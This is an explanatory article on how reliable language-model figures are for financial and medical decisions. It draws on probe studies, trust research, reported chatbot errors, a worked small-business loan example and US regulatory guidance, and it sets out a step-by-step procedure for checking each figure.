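Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when errors are rare. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, gives the share of alarms that point to a real error as

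πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of items that are wrong, s the share of errors found, and f the share of correct items flagged. Claude Sonnet 4 had no false alarms on 43 correct statements, but with so few statements its true rate could be as high as 8.2%. If 1% of accounts contained an error and Claude found 79% of those, a rate of 8.2% would mean that only about 9% of its alarms were real.

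People tend to miss errors rather than raise false alarms. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. Human reviewers found only 44–61% of the errors, depending on the type, but about 84% of their flags were correct. GPT-4o found 52–79%, but only 28–43% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o had also generated the errors, which may have helped it find them. Newer models may do better, but human reviewers missed so many errors that their approval doesn't prove a document correct.

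### Arithmetic errors in hidden states

A model's hidden states can contain the right digit even when the model writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and read its hidden states at the equals sign, just before it answered. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct first digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers. The model's own answer was wrong in about half of the examples, so the second probe could not have reached that accuracy just by predicting the model's answer.

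The probe might have learned to do the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the two input numbers, and these worked well by layer 5. A probe that could add should have found the answer at layer 5 too, but probes for the answer became accurate only in much later layers. They think the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the model doesn't fully use when it writes.

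If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Detectors that look for this disagreement, and others trained directly on right and wrong answers, were mostly more than 90% accurate. Without further training, the same detectors were about 85% accurate on addition steps within word problems.

Detecting an error was much easier than getting the model to correct it. One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, it corrected only 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. It corrected fewer errors when the wording was stronger.

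Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B on harder sums. One probe identified the correct digit 94.9% of the time, but another, trained to detect whether the model's digit was right, was accurate only 82.4% of the time. This fits their explanation that errors come from small slips in an estimated carry potential, which would leave no sharp boundary between right and wrong answers.

These experiments used small models and mostly tested addition. For an ordinary sum, a calculator takes less computation and is more reliable than a probe. The results are more useful as a reason to try probes on errors that a calculator can't catch, such as choosing the wrong operation.

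### A probe for financial questions

Wang tried this on the FinQA questions. The probe averages the hidden states from a layer two thirds of the way through the model, over all the tokens of the answer, to get a single list of numbers, h. It then calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. The table gives the AUROC on answers for which all eight repeats agreed. The output signals are token probabilities and self-assessment, and the table shows whichever did best.

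| Model | Best output signal | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The probe clearly did better, but 0.5 is too low a baseline. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which contain no knowledge of finance, and it still scored 0.63. That probe could only have picked up surface features of the text, such as those that mark a difficult question. The real probe also seems to detect difficulty to some extent, since a version that read the hidden states before the model had written anything scored 0.70 to 0.73.

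The probe had its largest advantage on wrong calculations and wrong signs. For sign errors, such as reporting that cash rose when it fell, the probe scored 0.74 to 0.81, while a combination of the output signals scored 0.47 to 0.61.

The probe did not transfer well to TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, which are shorter and ask about tables in annual reports. Training on one set and testing on the other lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output signals. Gorbett and colleagues saw a similar drop in detectors trained to find errors shared by two models, with scores falling to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. A company would therefore need a few thousand checked answers from its own task to train a probe, and would have to retrain it for a new task.

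Probes also require access to hidden states, which the leading commercial services don't offer. A possible workaround is to give the finished answer to an open model and read that model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues tried this on science questions that Qwen2.5-7B consistently got wrong. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen itself. Nobody in these studies tried it on financial figures or on answers from a leading commercial model.

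### Choosing which answers to review

Detectors with scores like these can help decide which answers a person should check first, but they can't certify that an answer is correct. Suppose Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 questions like those in FinQA. About 301 of the answers would be wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. The table uses Wang's results to compare three ways of choosing those 200.

| How the 200 are chosen | Errors caught | Errors left among the other 800 | Share of the 800 that are wrong |
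|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 241 | 30% |
| Lowest self-assessment | 111 | 190 | 24% |
| Lowest probe score | 135 | 166 | 21% |

The probe helps the reviewer catch more than twice as many errors for the same work, but about one in five of the unreviewed answers is still wrong, so they shouldn't be treated as checked. Reviewing 300 answers instead of 200 would catch about 175 errors and leave 126 among the other 700 answers, or 18%.

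Asking the same question repeatedly would also miss many of the remaining errors. Of the 301 wrong answers, about 186 are the same in all eight repeats, and the probe's 200 include only about 74 of those. The benefit also depends on the model, since for Llama the probe caught no more errors than a combination of the output signals did. Wang's automatic marking was wrong for an estimated 4–6% of answers, so small differences mean little.

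The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong answer. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study, who had the harder task of searching whole documents, found about half of the errors. If a reviewer recognised 60% of the 135 wrong answers that the probe selected, they would correct 81, leaving 220 errors among the 1,000 answers.

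## Using the numbers in a high-stakes decision

The firm's owner now has five figures from the model and has to decide whether to borrow $240,000. Checking every figure thoroughly could take days, so the owner needs to know which errors would change the decision. The way a figure is presented is a poor guide to its accuracy, because people tend to trust precise numbers and long explanations whether or not they are right.

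### Why precise figures persuade

People usually give exact numbers when they feel sure of them, so listeners take exactness as a sign of confidence. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a study in which participants judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" to be more confident than those who said "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people played a price-guessing game for money. They saw suggestions such as $60 or $63 from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise estimates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* attributes this preference to perceived confidence, not expertise.

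A number's precision also changes the estimates people make from it. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told 112 Americans that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75, and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, their guesses were $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one, a large effect (0.82 standard deviations). When a computer program seemed to have worked out the price, precision made almost no difference (0.1 standard deviations).

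They attribute this to people expecting a speaker, but not a program, to give only as much detail as is useful. A second experiment fits this explanation. Hearing that a basketball player made 50.2% of his shots, rather than 50%, raised the average guess for a player ranked three places lower from 41.0% to 47.3%. The extra precision had no clear effect on guesses for a player ranked about a hundred places lower, for whom a difference of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters.

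A chatbot is a program, but it answers in sentences like a person, and a 2013 experiment can't show how people treat its numbers. If they read those numbers as they would a person's, the precision will mislead them, because a model can write extra digits without any basis for them.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own token probabilities, which the participants could not see. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

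| Model | Token probabilities | People's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of that information reached the readers. On the exam questions, the readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the opening expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

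Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments for which the wording matched the model's token probabilities. These judgments were closer to the model's true accuracy and better at picking out wrong answers, but the participants' own exam answers did not improve. Across the exam experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

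This is probably because most participants did not know the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. The owner is better placed, because they can call the lender if warned that the 7.2% interest rate is uncertain. However, the models in the study are old, and most of the questions were not about quantities. When a current chatbot says "I'm fairly sure", that also may not match its token probabilities.

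### Wrong figures that reached the public

In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools. Its experts gave the tools overall scores of 55 to 71 out of 100. One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Tracing the models' figures back to the question would not have exposed the mistake, because the wrong number came from the user. People also need to check the figures they put in a question.

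In a survey of 4,189 adults for the same investigation, 47% of those who used AI to search the web said they trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Among frequent users, the share was 65%.

Six months later, *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Jenkin, 2026) tested the free version of ChatGPT on savings accounts and found that most of the rates it gave were wrong. Some errors hardly mattered. ChatGPT gave the average one-year rate as 3.85% instead of 3.79%, a difference of £15 a year on £25,000. But it also recommended an account that it listed at 4.5% when the account actually paid 3.75%, a difference of about £190 a year on the same balance.

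ChatGPT also told Jenkin that the UK's compensation scheme protects savings of up to £85,000. The limit had risen to £120,000 more than three months earlier. When Jenkin asked again, ChatGPT repeated the old figure. It gave the right one, with a link to the scheme's website, only when Jenkin asked for the source. At worst, this error would have led a saver to spread money over more banks than necessary.

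Incomplete medical advice from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, could have done more harm. The summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests but, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, left out that the values depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and other conditions. The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, warned that people with serious liver disease could conclude that their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment. The charity did not report that any patient had been harmed.

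Google removed some of its AI health summaries in January 2026 (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, *Guardian*). A charity says that a differently worded search may still bring up a misleading summary.

### Working through the loan

Suppose the lender requires the firm's annual operating profit to be at least 1.25 times its loan payments. At 7.2% interest, the payments come to $33,737 a year, so the firm needs a profit of $42,171. This year's profit is $41,600, or 1.23 times the payments, which is $571 too low. If the model took last year's $46,100 from the neighbouring column, the ratio would be 1.37 and the loan would appear to pass.

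The table shows the ratio for both profit figures at three interest rates.

| Operating profit used | 6.2% interest | 7.2% interest | 8.2% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41,600 (this year) | 1.29, passes | 1.23, fails | 1.18, fails |
| $46,100 (last year) | 1.43, passes | 1.37, passes | 1.31, passes |

A rate one point higher raises the payments by only about 4.5% and doesn't change the result in either row. But with the correct profit, a rate one point lower turns a fail into a pass. How much an error matters depends on its size, its direction, and how close the result is to the limit.

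Using the wrong column also makes the interest rate seem less important than it is. An owner who believed that profit was $46,100 would find that the loan passes at any rate up to about 9.2%, and might conclude that the exact rate doesn't matter. With the correct profit, a rate of about 6.9% reverses the result. The owner should therefore confirm the profit before testing anything else.

The next table gives the value at which each figure would reverse the lender's decision, with the other figures unchanged.

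| Figure | Value used | Value at which the loan passes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $41,600 | $42,171 or more |
| Interest rate | 7.2% | About 6.9% or less |
| Ratio the lender requires | 1.25 | 1.23 or less |
| Amount borrowed | $240,000 | About $236,700 or less |

All four are close to the values used, so the owner should get each figure from the accounts or the lender. The result also depends on how the lender defines profit. Some lenders add back depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment, and $571 of depreciation would be enough for the loan to pass. Because the loan fails so narrowly, the owner could instead ask to borrow $236,000.

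The firm could pass the lender's test and still be unable to afford the loan, because the test uses this year's profit and the firm will repay out of future profits. This year the firm kept about 30.6% of its sales as gross profit and spent $145,400 on overheads. If neither changes, a 4.2% fall in sales, from $612,000 to about $586,000, would leave only enough operating profit to make the payments. So the forecast of next year's sales, which the lender's test doesn't use, may matter more to the owner than any other figure.

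The owner can ask the model for a range for those sales and work out what would happen at the low end. If the model's 90% range starts at $540,000, operating profit at that level would be $19,600, and the firm would be about $14,100 short for the year. The owner then has to decide whether the firm's savings could cover the shortfall. Models' ranges are usually too narrow, so a somewhat lower figure is worth trying too.

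The default rate of similar firms affects neither calculation. It is worth the owner's time only if some plausible rate would lead the owner to turn down the loan.

### How errors add up

A reply that contains several figures is less reliable than any one of them. If each of five figures has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

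If a decision depends on five figures, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. With 20 such figures, it falls to 36%. For all five figures to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Errors in one reply are often related. A wrong interest rate, for example, makes the monthly payment wrong too. If we don't assume independence, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 75%, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 95%, if they always did.

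The owner can remove much of this risk with three quick checks: finding the profit in the accounts, getting the rate from the lender and recalculating the payment. Only the default rate and the sales forecast would then be unconfirmed. If each of those had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole set is right would rise to about 90%. A 95% chance is generous for a sales forecast, but the lender's test would no longer depend on any unchecked figure from the model.

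### A procedure for checking

The same approach works for other decisions, and it has five steps:

1. Label each figure as recalled, read from a document, calculated, estimated or forecast. The label determines which checks can work. A model can suggest the labels, but its account of where a figure came from may be false.
2. Ask for a source or a calculation. A figure from a document needs its page, row, column heading and unit. A recalled figure needs a link to a current page, and a calculated one needs a formula and inputs that someone can rerun in code. For an estimate or forecast, ask for the starting data and a 90% range. Treat any figure that comes with none of these as a guess.
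3. Work out what value of each figure would reverse the decision, and start with the figures that are closest to that value.
4. Decide how sure you need to be. If a wrong answer would cost L times as much as a right one would gain, act only when your confidence is above L/(1 + L).
5. Name the person who will check each figure, and the record they will check it against.

The third and fourth steps also show how much effort to put into a check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the profit figure is wrong enough to reverse the owner's decision, and a wrong decision would cost $60,000. A check that is sure to find the error is worth up to $3,000 (0.05 × $60,000), and opening the accounts takes only a minute. A market study to estimate the default rate more precisely might cost more than $3,000 without changing the decision.

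For the loan, the result could look like this:

| Figure | Kind | What to ask the model for | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | Read from a document | Row, column heading and unit | The owner, in the accounts |
| Interest rate | Recalled | A link to a current page | The lender, with a written quote |
| Monthly payment | Calculated | Formula and inputs | The owner, by rerunning it with the quoted rate |
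| Next year's sales | Forecast | Starting figures and a 90% range | The accountant, by testing the low end |
| Default rate | Estimated | Related data and a range | Nobody, unless it could change the decision |

The same steps apply to a blood test, where the decision changes at the limit of the normal range. A patient whose result is close to that limit needs the laboratory's own range for their age and sex. If the result is ten times the limit, the exact limit makes no difference because the patient needs a doctor quickly either way.

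People often skip the last step, even in large professional firms. The accounting firm KPMG published a report on AI and withdrew it about eight months later, after several organisations said that its claims about them were untrue or misleading (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). GPTZero, which detects AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI hallucinations. The disputed claims were about how the organisations used AI and were not shown to involve wrong figures, but the failure to check was the same. Asking the organisations before publication would probably have exposed the errors.

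Giving the checker a narrow task helps. Human reviewers who searched whole financial documents for planted errors found only about half of them. Comparing one figure with one cell is much easier. When a document contains hundreds of figures, a reviewer can start with the ones that could change the decision and the ones an error detector ranks as most suspicious.

### What US regulators ask of financial firms

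US banks have long followed official guidance on the risks of quantitative models, such as those that score borrowers. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced the 2011 framework, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance does not cover AI agents or generative AI, including language models, which the official bulletin calls "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker.

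Even for ordinary models, the guidance is not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a KPMG alert, however, regulators can still criticise a bank if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI, which could lead to further measures.

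FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, gives them more specific advice on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the practices the report describes include testing models for accuracy, logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version produced each output, and having people validate the results. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms test a model before they deploy it and again as the model or its use changes.

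The owner could do some of this for free. Saving the question, the answer, the model's name and the date makes it possible to find out later where a figure came from.

The guidance for banks and brokers doesn't cover a business owner who asks a general chatbot about a loan. The lender will calculate the ratio itself before it approves the loan, so it would probably notice that the profit came from the wrong year. But the lender does this to protect its own money, and the owner may already have signed a lease or ordered equipment.

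### Models compared with human advisers

The alternative to a model's figures is usually a person's, and people make mistakes too. During the 2025 tax season, TIGTA, which audits the US tax authority, sent staff unannounced to the authority's help centres, where each visitor asked one of three common questions about tax law. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026) reports that employees gave a wrong answer in 28 (46%) of the 61 visits that led to full assistance.

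That rate is not an estimate for all help centres, because the auditors chose locations partly by where their own staff were available. Twenty of the 28 wrong answers also concerned a single question, about how to recover one spouse's share of a tax refund. The employer required employees to use software that leads them through a series of questions to the correct answer, but they did not always use it.

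The closest figure for models looks worse. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports a test by Saturn, a British company that provides AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked 17 current models 121 personal finance questions, five times each. On average, 43% of the answers passed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time. The average pass rate was 12% on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

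Saturn marked strictly and has a commercial interest in the result. It failed any answer that left out a required figure, rule, warning or deadline, and more than half of the failures were for incomplete answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. Failure rates of 57% for models and 46% for tax officials don't show that the officials were better, because the questions were different and human advisers might also fail often under Saturn's marking.

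The results are less one-sided when models and people do the same task. GPT-5 roughly tied with economists at nowcasting, and GPT-4o found more planted errors than human reviewers did but raised more false alarms.

Researchers have also compared the advice itself, rather than the accuracy of its figures. King's College London (2026) reports that most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility, though fees cancelled out much of the advisers' advantage. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey) describes research in which models sensibly encouraged people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they aged, but often failed to adjust properly to shocks such as unemployment. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that AI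 could provide cheap guidance to offset some advisers' high fees, biases and conflicts of interest.

The best argument for using a model is its low cost, since many people would otherwise have no advice at all. A model can find the profit in the accounts, calculate the payment and repeat the calculation for a dozen interest rates in less time than it takes to book an appointment. The owner can confirm those results in a few minutes. If the owner can also afford an hour with an accountant, the best use of that hour is reviewing the sales forecast, because a fall in sales of about 4% would leave the firm barely able to make the payment, and the owner has no record to check the forecast against.
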